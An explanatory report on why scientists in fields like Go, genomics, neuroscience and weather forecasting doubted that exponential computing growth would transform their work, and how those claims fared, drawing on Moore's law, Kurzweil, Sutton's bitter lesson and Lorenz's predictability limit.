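# Why scientists in complex fields say computing trends will not reach them, and how those claims have fared

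## The claim and the trends it disputes

Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate since the 1960s, and computers have become more capable as a result. This report calls that growth the computing trend. Specialists in biology, weather forecasting, linguistics, mathematics, medicine and other fields have often said that it will not transform their own subject, because the subject is too intricate, or that it will do so much later than elsewhere. This report calls such statements exceptionalism claims. Some failed within a few years, others have held for decades, and some are still too early to judge.

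### Go, 1997 to 2016

In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Attention turned to Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," said Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

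The arithmetic seemed to support his claim. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a typical turn, and a Go player has about 200. Programs like Deep Blue choose a move by examining each option, the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, so the number of positions multiplies at every step. Four moves lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Even after discarding most lines of play, a Go program that looked 14 moves ahead would have to examine about ten thousand trillion positions. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, and a machine that fast would need a year and a half to choose one move.

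Judging a position was arguably a bigger problem than speed. A chess program can do this roughly by adding up the value of the pieces. Nobody had a similar formula for Go, where a single stone can turn a large territory from safe to lost. David Fotland, an engineer who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told The New York Times that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". A Taiwanese foundation had promised $1.4 million to any program that beat a human champion before the offer expired in 2000, and Go programmers were hoping to have the deadline extended by a century or two.

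They needed sixteen years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul, according to Google DeepMind. Hut had predicted it would take a hundred years, and it took nineteen. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told the same reporter in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

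AlphaGo overcame both obstacles of 1997 by learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs fit the examples they receive. The policy network proposes likely moves, so the search can ignore most of the 200. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who is winning, a judgement that nobody had managed to write down as a formula.

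Fotland was largely right about brute force, but faster machines still mattered a great deal, in a way that few people in 1997 were discussing. Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did, according to Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*. But AlphaGo used far more computing power, roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. That estimate is loose because the exact number of processors is unknown. Much of the power went into judging each position, because running AlphaGo's two networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than applying the older rules of thumb.

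Hut did not build Go programs, and it would be unfair to blame the error on him alone. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years, but they named no experts, and as members of the winning team they had reason to stress how surprising the win was. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a specialist who had helped to build Deep Blue, did get the date right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he forecast that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He reasoned that newer chips, the use of 480 of them in parallel and another decade of hardware progress would together give a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. This was trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending a measured past rate of change without modelling its causes. But Hsu expected a machine to reach that strength by brute force, which is not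 how it happened, so his correct date is only modest support for the method.

### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Part of Hsu's million came from Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, the director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should hold to make each one cheapest. He gave the current figure as 50, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The projection came true, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

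A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal intervals of time. If it doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d*. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty by 1,048,576. Moore's forecast was for ten doublings, from 64 components to 65,536.

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over a decade. Hsu expected Moore's law to bring a hundredfold gain in ten years, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. Doubling every two years would bring a 32-fold gain. People often attribute the 18-month figure to Moore, but in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he denied ever giving it.

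Hut's forecast of a century for Go left time for fifty doublings at Moore's rate, which would multiply computing power by about a million billion. To expect Go programs to need that long, one had to think either that the growth would stop early or that even this much computing would hardly help. The move that would have taken Deep Blue a year and a half would take three minutes after eighteen doublings. At two years each, those doublings take 36 years, which leads to 2033. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power in Go programs had actually doubled about every year since 1990, and at that pace the date is 2015. That date is close to AlphaGo's victory partly by luck, since a fast search would still have had no good way to judge positions. But lack of speed alone would have held Go programs back for a few decades at most.

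Moore counted components, but computing power per dollar is a more useful measure for someone with a problem to solve. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it as the number of arithmetic operations per second that a graphics processing unit (GPU) can perform for each dollar of its price, adjusted for inflation. GPUs do most of the computation in modern AI. In longer-run data from the research group Epoch AI, their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For AI chips sold from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI measured growth of about 49% a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the newer series uses a different unit and gives more weight to the chips that sold most. Growth in the newer series was also uneven. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to a new generation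 of chips.

| Rate | Doubling time | Years for ten doublings (×1,024) | Years for twenty doublings (×1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 1 year | 10 | 20 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 | 34 |
| Moore's revision of 1975 | 2 years | 20 | 40 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs, longer run | 2.46 years | 25 | 49 |

### A regularity of industry

None of these rates is a constant of physics. The historian November (2018) writes in *More than Moore's Mores* that Moore's law "is not a law of nature" and places it under economics or human behaviour. Moore took much the same view. In 1965 he saw no fundamental barrier to the growth he projected and thought it needed only engineering effort. In 1997 he told Scientific American that the law had become, in one respect, a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and spent what it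 took.

They also coordinated their work. Intel, which Moore co-founded after leaving Fairchild, could keep to the schedule only if other firms developed the materials and machines in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, a business history published in 2020, describes how Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and created national and later international roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the work.

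The trend has become more expensive to sustain. Moore put the industry's research spending in 1997 at $20 billion to $30 billion a year, and a single Intel factory could cost more than $2.5 billion. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The straight line on the chart does not show this increase in effort. Anyone who extends the line assumes that investors will keep paying for more effort and that physics will allow the result. Both assumptions have held for a long time.

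### Three claims that need different evidence

A specialist who doubts that computing will transform a field may mean that the trend will stop, that it will continue but not affect the field, or that the field will change much later than enthusiasts say. People confuse these three claims in conversation and in newspapers. The claims should be judged separately, because evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

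Whether the trend will stop depends on chips, factories and money, on which biologists and linguists have no special authority. Moore himself, in Fox News' *Moore's Law Won't Last Forever, Says Moore*, gave his law another ten to fifteen years because "any physical quantity growing exponentially predicts disaster". The relevant evidence is the measured rate and the cost of sustaining it, but the rate must be specified. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Moore's law was breaking down, while Epoch AI shows performance per dollar still climbing three years later. These findings are compatible because the number of components on a chip and the work done per dollar are separate quantities.

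Software also affects the trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. For leading models, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, much faster than hardware alone can explain. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Even so, a halt in chip-making would not immediately stop the growth in what a dollar of computing can do.

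A claim that computing has no bearing on a field needs evidence from inside that field. Somebody has to check whether using more computing goes with better results, as Thompson and colleagues did for Go and four other areas. One easy mistake is to judge computing in general by a single method. Fotland's remark concerned only one method, which could be worthless even if computing in general is useful. Another easy mistake is to measure the wrong result. November reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to just over $2,000 in 2015, a nearly 50,000-fold drop, when Moore's law would have given a 128-fold drop. Leaders in genomics boasted of beating Moore's law, but doctors were still asking how the cheap data would improve care, which sequencing costs don't show.

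A prediction that something will happen "much later" can be tested only if it gives a date and an event that everyone will recognise. To his credit, Hut gave both, which is why his error is so plain. A win for the machines could have refuted his forecast in any year, but nothing could have fully confirmed it before 2097. Sceptics who say "later" can also be right. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years. It took forty, as Hsu noted in IEEE Spectrum, so a sceptic who had said it would take much longer than Simon predicted would have been right.

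### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for the pattern, and more than one may hold in the same field. Specialists may look only one step ahead, judging the future by the next obstacle and leaving out the doublings that come after it, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued. They may be right that their subject's complexity is a real obstacle, one that grows as research uncovers more of it. Computing may speed up only part of a field's work, while experiments, clinical trials or data gathering continue at their old pace and hold back the rest. Or the claims may reflect professional interests and habits of judgement, since experts have reputations to protect and tend to trust their own reading of a case over a formula.

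Go is a poor test of the idea that slow work outside the computer holds a field back, because a Go program can generate its own training data without waiting for lab experiments, patients or crops. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

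## The view that specialists look only one step ahead

In a letter printed in Scientific American in January 2004, Ray Kurzweil argued that scientists look only one step ahead. The magazine's editors had doubted his forecasts about brain research and machine intelligence. In *Planning A Head*, Kurzweil (2003) agreed that the magazine had described the coming decade of neuroscience well, but asked what would happen after that. He wrote that scientists are reluctant to look past the next generation of technology because they "are trained to be conservative in their outlook and expectations".

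Kurzweil thinks that looking only one step ahead did no harm when a generation of technology lasted longer than a human generation. By 2003, he estimated that one lasted five to eight years. At a constant pace, the next thirty years would include four to six generations of technology. He counted a dozen because he believes the pace doubles every decade, which would fit about a hundred years of change at the 2003 rate into those thirty years.

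He also blames instinct. In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that people evolved to guess where a moving animal would be a moment later, and a straight line is good enough for that. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) adds that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Something that doubles every ten years grows about 7% in the first year. Anyone who assumes it will grow by that same amount every year expects it to roughly triple in thirty years, but it would grow eightfold.

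Straight-line intuition would affect everybody, though, so it cannot explain why specialists should be more doubtful than outsiders. Kurzweil attributes their greater doubt to their training and to what he calls "scientist's pessimism", in which people absorbed in the details of today's problem fail to allow for the better tools they will soon have. His example is the internet in 1985, which had tens of thousands of nodes and was doubling every year. Engineers could then add only a few thousand nodes a year worldwide, and few of them imagined the tens of millions that another ten doublings would bring. He accepts that people also make the opposite mistake, as investors did in the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000.

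In one exchange in the book, Kurzweil and a specialist disagree about how quickly progress will speed up. The specialist, a Nobel prizewinner, told him that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a century at the current pace, but reduced the estimate to 25 years by assuming that the pace would double every decade. (A smooth doubling gives about 30.) His estimate assumes that nanotechnology will speed up as fast as technology in general, which people who make exceptionalism claims deny.

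### The comparison with a gas

Kurzweil says a thirty-year forecast does not require knowing which inventions will succeed. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, and in the paper of that name he describes a feedback loop in which a technology becomes more cost-effective, people therefore put more resources into it, and the rate of growth itself increases.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this reasoning. *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) defended it by comparing technology to a gas, whose pressure and temperature follow precise laws even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, he argued, any one research project may fail, but the price and performance of computing follow a steady trend because they depend on thousands of projects.

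Kurzweil's comparison with a gas explains how a trend can be predictable when its parts are not, but it proves less than he wants. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, so their deviations cancel out. Chip-making depends on a small number of firms that deliberately followed a common roadmap. If they run short of money or reach the same physical limit, their failures will not cancel out. The gas laws also don't predict where a single molecule will go, and a biologist who asks whether computing will explain a particular disease is asking that kind of question.

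The gas laws also apply to gases in general, whereas Kurzweil chose which technologies to plot. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of cherry-picking by leaving out plenty of technologies that have broken his law. Cars are a fair example, since, as November points out, a typical car built in 2016 had dozens of computers and still performed about as well as one built fifty years earlier.

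### The genome story

Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which began in 1990 with a target of fifteen years. He told the story to Fortune's O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, and again in an interview with Think with Google. In his telling, the project had finished only 1% of the genome after seven years, and critics concluded that the whole would take 700. But the amount finished was doubling every year, he says, so it needed only seven more doublings to pass 100%, and the project finished seven years later.

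His book goes back to 1990, when biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome. Reaching the whole genome from there takes a little over thirteen doublings. At one doubling a year, that leads to 2003, which matches the year the project finished.

The sceptical biochemists expected sequencing to speed up, but they underestimated by how much. At the 1990 pace, sequencing the human genome would have taken ten thousand years. By Kurzweil's own account, they expected it to take a century or more, so they had allowed for the work to go up to a hundred times faster on average.

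Kurzweil names none of these critics, and other specialists did much better. The project's planners set the 2005 target themselves and finished two years early and under budget. November's history also mentions Walter Gilbert, a pioneer of genomics, who in 1986 called for a draft by 2000, the year it arrived. On Kurzweil's curve, only 8% of the genome should have been finished by then. A draft is not a finished sequence, so the two may not be comparable, but the yearly doubling looks like a simplification.

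A 2002 meeting supports Kurzweil's argument better than the story he usually tells. The National Human Genome Research Institute, the US agency that funded much of the work, had gathered people to discuss the field's long-term future. According to November, the conventional wisdom was that refining Sanger sequencing, the standard method since 1977, could cut costs a hundredfold in five years. That would still leave a genome at $100,000 or more. When somebody suggested a thousand dollars, others rolled their eyes. By 2015 the cost was just over $2,000. The experts understood what the existing method could do but found it hard to believe in whatever would replace it, which is very close to what Kurzweil describes.

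Extending the past trend would not have predicted the cost of sequencing a genome either. Between 2001 and 2007 that cost fell tenfold, to about $10 million. Anyone who projected that rate to 2015 would have forecast roughly $460,000, more than two hundred times the actual cost. The cost fell faster because the institute adopted the thousand-dollar goal and paid for risky new methods, including $90 million for nanopore sequencing alone.

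### Cheap sequences and slow medicine

Sequencing costs fell below even an optimistic forecast, but medicine did not keep up. In 2014 the Journal of the American Medical Association urged doctors to be careful with genomic data. In the same issue, a small study by physicians at Stanford found that sequencing patients' whole genomes produced little more than confusion and waste, because each patient had a huge number of unique variations and doctors had no tools for interpreting them. The genome institute had said in 2011 not to expect a noticeable effect on healthcare until after 2020. November wrote in 2018 that the typical patient had not yet benefited.

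Critics of Kurzweil pointed to the gap. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the New York Times reporter Nicholas Wade, who wrote ten years after the draft human genome that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common disease.

Replying in *The new era of health + medicine*, Kurzweil (2011) wrote that collecting the genome had been an exponential process, but conceded that finishing it was only the start of the "even more daunting" process of understanding it. He compared genes to lines of code in a program, which work together and seldom have one function each. He said that knowledge of these processes was also growing exponentially. He could cite the amount of data and its cost as evidence for sequencing, but he gave no measure of understanding, so nobody can check his claim about it.

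Kurzweil's own example of a shortsighted specialist was James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. At a conference in 2003, Watson predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a gene, and that drugs for people were five to ten years away. Eight years later, he reported that researchers were still working on the drugs and were optimistic.

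An example from before genomics dates to 1956, when James Shannon, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), tried to buy an IBM computer for its scientists. The heads of the institutes opposed him because they had no significant projects to run on it. Shannon bought it anyway with discretionary funds, but no institute would give it space, and it ended up in the basement of a building that housed animals. By late 1960 he had found about $40 million for biomedical computing, which paid for a dozen major centres. These had produced no publicly recognised medical breakthrough by 1964, so the institute heads were roughly right about the first eight years, although they were badly wrong about the next fifty.

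Robert Ledley, a dentist turned computer scientist, did look far ahead. In 1955 he published a method for working out the genetic code, the rules by which DNA specifies proteins, by testing about 2.4 billion billion combinations. Computers of the time would have needed millions of years. A good home computer of 2016 could have done it in months, the sort of gain Kurzweil wants scientists to expect. But Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei had already cracked the code with laboratory experiments in 1961.

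### Sutton's bitter lesson

Kurzweil says little about why a specialist's knowledge should matter less as computers improve. Rich Sutton offers a reason from his own field, AI. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computing have far outperformed methods built on human expertise.

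His explanation starts with the length of a research project. If computing power doubles every two years, a three-year project ends with less than three times the power it had at the start. The sensible way to improve a program in that time is to build in what people know about the subject, which works and which researchers find satisfying. Over twenty years, however, computing power grows about a thousandfold. Hand-written rules gain little from that, because a faster machine only applies the same rules sooner. Search and learning gain more, because the program can examine more possibilities or absorb more examples. Built-in knowledge may even become a hindrance, because it complicates the program and researchers do not want to discard years of work.

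This account is more convincing than Kurzweil's, partly because it can be true even if specialists are good at arithmetic. Each team makes a reasonable choice for the few years it has, but the field as a whole still backs the wrong methods.

Sutton's first example is chess. He writes that most computer chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 by deep search on special hardware. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The first objection had some merit, as Go later showed.

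The speech example matters more for exceptionalism claims because the losing methods drew on real expertise in a complicated human subject. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some teams built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and attach a probability to each step and each sound. The statistical methods needed far more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate language processing in general. Neural networks later performed even better, with less built-in knowledge and more data.

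Modern vision systems still contain some human design. Sutton notes that they keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image and so assumes that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears. His lesson is therefore about how much to build in, and it allows a few very general assumptions.

### Knowledge that comes in with the data

The main objection since 2019 concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which many people treat as the best proof that Sutton was right. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that they may show the opposite, because they depend on the scale of human data as well as computation. Researchers stopped writing their own knowledge into the program, but the training text still supplies knowledge from other people.

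The essay, which appeared on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, contrasts games with language. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, and the information in them is uniformly good. People have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Text produced by a model still depends on human writing, since the model learned from it. Rogers adds that developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and likens this to the old practice of writing rules by hand.

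The objection suggests that a field's resistance to computing may depend more on how much of the subject people have recorded than on how intricate it is. Genomics fits this quite well. By 2014 doctors could get a patient's sequence cheaply, but they had no comparable record of what each variation did. The objection doesn't support the specialists who wanted to design the system around their own theories.

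Sutton is unsure whether LLMs are an example of his bitter lesson. When Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he said that they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which he would see as another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel thought LLMs could be the starting point for such learning, and pointed out that they had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a program can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but must learn from experience how the physical world behaves. Empirical scientists who doubt that computing alone will transform their work could make a similar argument.

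Sutton's admirers tend to leave out two other remarks he made. He said the success of neural networks with language had surprised him because "language seemed different", so even he had half expected an exception to the bitter lesson. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for the next seventy.

An essay that Econlib published in February 2026 finds that the evidence since 2019 from games, language and vision mostly supports Sutton. Its author doubts that scaling can continue forever, given the limits on energy and data, and expects progress to need cleverer algorithms. This hardly contradicts Sutton, who called for better general-purpose learning. The essay also describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans that is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view. In the model, greater scale steadily improves average performance but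 does not eliminate confident mistakes on tasks that closely resemble ones a system does well. Fields that can tolerate occasional errors will therefore benefit from scale sooner than those that cannot.

### What the argument needs

Kurzweil or Sutton can be right about a field only if the quantity that improves with computing tracks the field's goal. It does in chess, where the goal is to win, and in speech recognition, where the goal is to get the words right and anyone can count the errors. The cost of sequencing DNA did not track health in this way. When a consulting firm credited the Human Genome Project with nearly $796 billion in economic impact, the economist Bruce Weinberg complained that it should have asked how many lives the work had saved.

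The trend also has to continue for long enough. Kurzweil replies to those who expect it to stop that it has already continued through several changes of technology. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he traces computing per dollar from the relays of 1939 through vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, and puts the total gain at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months. This record is impressive, and is a much better reason for confidence than Moore's law alone, which covers only integrated circuits.

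Other exponential trends have not held up as well. In a 2009 documentary described by Think with Google, Kurzweil said that solar technology was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all of America's energy needs. At that rate, it would have reached that point in 2025. In the TWiT interview, recorded in 2025, he expected solar power to replace the world's other energy sources in about another ten years. The last doubling has to add as much as all the growth before it. Sequence data could grow that much by running more and faster machines, but doubling solar power requires building as many panels as the world already has.

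## The view that complexity is a real obstacle

More computing power helps a field less if the problem grows as people work on it. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay MIT Technology Review published in October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that the brain is such a problem. The singularity is the moment, which Kurzweil puts around 2045, when machines surpass all human abilities. In an extract reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves accept that it might happen one day, but expect it to be "a very long time coming".

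### Hardware, software and the complexity brake

The research project AI Impacts outlines Allen and Greaves's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that machines intelligent enough to bring about a singularity would need new software as well as fast hardware, because running the programs of 2011 faster would not make them more intelligent. They considered three ways to get the software. Researchers could learn how the brain produces thought and turn that into a program, copy a brain in enough detail that the copy worked, or invent an equivalent from scratch.

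Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and they saw no sign of one. Progress had been irregular. Neuroscientists had not expected long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, or how far an adult brain can rewire itself. Allen and Greaves also thought the work gets harder as it goes on, an effect they called the complexity brake. In their view, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become.

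Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a copy works only if its makers know how each part behaves. In a passage covered by Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves argued by analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate how it flies. They also believed that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was not improving exponentially and that the complexity brake would slow it too.

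AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. Without those measures, "slow" and "far to go" do not establish "not by 2045". Kurzweil had no such measures either. A year earlier, the biologist PZ Myers had complained that Kurzweil could just as easily have picked five years or fifty.

Kurzweil answered the point about software by saying that algorithms improve too. He cited the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms alone doubled in speed roughly once a year.

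That refutes the idea that software doesn't improve while hardware does, but it is much weaker evidence against Allen and Greaves. The planning problem came with a list of constraints and a cost to minimise, so anyone could tell when an algorithm had improved. Allen and Greaves were talking about software that nobody knew how to specify.

### What a genome can tell you about a brain

Kurzweil also thought the brain was manageable because its design has to fit into the genome. The human genome has three billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Each pair carries two bits, so the genome holds about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that compressing it to remove repetition would leave 50 million bytes. He said about half of that describes the brain, which is equivalent to a million lines of code. Scientific American quoted his conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million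 times simpler than it appears".

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers called this utterly false. In his view, the genome is the data and the program is development itself, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He picked a few brain proteins from a public database to show what Kurzweil's arithmetic leaves out. One of them, RHEB, is a chain of only 184 amino acids. It helps switch on one group of proteins that controls cell growth and inhibits another. Researchers had to discover this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest.

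Myers also complained that nobody could yet compute how a protein folds from its sequence. Researchers overcame that obstacle within about ten years. He formally predicted that a harder task, getting a computer to describe everything an unknown protein does from its sequence, would still be impossible in 2020. He was right, and nobody can do it yet.

The neurologist Steven Novella mostly took Myers's side, though he thought Myers was too harsh. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, Novella (2010) objected to Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. He wrote that there is no brain that has not interacted with its environment, since the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to speech.

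Novella also tried to explain why the genome project had supported Kurzweil's argument so well. He argued that the last tenth of a genome is about as hard to read as the first. In other problems, each further one per cent improvement might be ten times as hard as the last, which would cancel out exponential growth in the tools. His example was speech recognition, where he saw diminishing returns in 2010, but neural networks soon made it much better.

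Kurzweil made two replies, which should be judged separately. He said that the brain uses repetition to build about 100 trillion connections from tens of millions of bytes of design information. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Engineers could therefore study how a module works and reproduce its function without copying every cell. According to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

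This works where researchers know the function. Novella granted that it might hold for the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view, and noted that researchers had made the most progress there. Nobody could say, for abstract thought and planning, how a pattern of connections amounts to a single word. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, added that the neurons in the repeated pattern all differ in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify.

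Kurzweil's argument from the genome is stronger than Myers allowed, but it proves less than Kurzweil thought. Myers compared it to counting the transistors in a chip and concluding that all the world's operating systems and games must be simple. Kurzweil had already accepted that experience adds a great deal of information, and said that AI systems learn too. The genome is reasonable evidence of a limit on what a designer has to specify before learning begins, provided that the chemistry that turns genes into cells is already in place. An embryo has that chemistry, but a programmer would have to supply it.

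A short design can also be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits. The rules of Go fit on a page, but in 1997 no program played it well.

### Errors that double

Complexity is sometimes a mathematical property, and an argument based on it then need not depend on how intricate researchers find their subject. Weather is the standard example. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some fixed size. If errors double every *d* days, cutting the initial error tenfold therefore extends the useful forecast by *d* × log₂10 days, or about 3.3 doubling times. For a doubling time of two days, that is about 6.6 days.

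Each further tenfold cut in measurement error adds another 6.6 days. Such improvements are expensive, but this formula sets no final limit.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in smaller motions and so grow faster.

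Suppose a model with perfect observations can forecast seven days ahead, and that each halving of the boxes also halves the doubling time of the smallest errors. The first halving adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, the next 0.875. The total gets closer and closer to 14 days and never passes it:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14

Each halving also takes more computation than the last. Halving the width of the boxes in both horizontal directions, and halving the time steps to match, needs roughly eight times the computation. Ten halvings would need about a billion times as much, or sixty years of growth at the rate of Moore's law, and the tenth would lengthen the forecast by ten minutes. This is the strongest kind of exceptionalism claim, because it means that computing growth will not help even if the whole trend continues.

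The limit is uncertain. Palmer writes that nobody knows whether the equations of fluid flow really have this property, a question related to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes Lorenz's theory as widely accepted, but reports the main objection to his calculation, that it used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for a kind of turbulence that the equation does not suit. According to Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, the familiar figure of two weeks came from a 1966 report, not from Lorenz. In that report, errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. More recent experiments put the limit a little higher, at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

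Vonich and Hakim think the limit on weather prediction may be much higher. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. Over 732 start times, the average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, some skill lasted for 33 days. But the method requires data on the actual outcome, which a forecaster doesn't have in advance. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by 21% at best, so much of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's own faults.

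*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat this as a refutation of Lorenz. It found that AI weather models normally lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which his limit depends, and traced this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without inheriting their errors. Four versions of one model, Pangu-Weather, show a trade-off between realistic error growth and forecast length. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that steps one hour at a time, small errors grew quickly, more like they do in the real atmosphere, and forecasts were useful for two days.

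So a model can forecast better by being less faithful to the system it forecasts. People who argue from complexity usually overlook this possibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older calculation that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current models train on about forty years. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, and it may well have been right for that method. Fotland's remark about brute force in Go had the same weakness, since it also assumed a particular method.

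### Hard problems and good enough answers

Computer scientists have their own version of the argument. For some problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. Ten cities allow 181,440 routes, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. If a field's central problems are like this, even a millionfold increase in computing power will let it solve only slightly larger ones.

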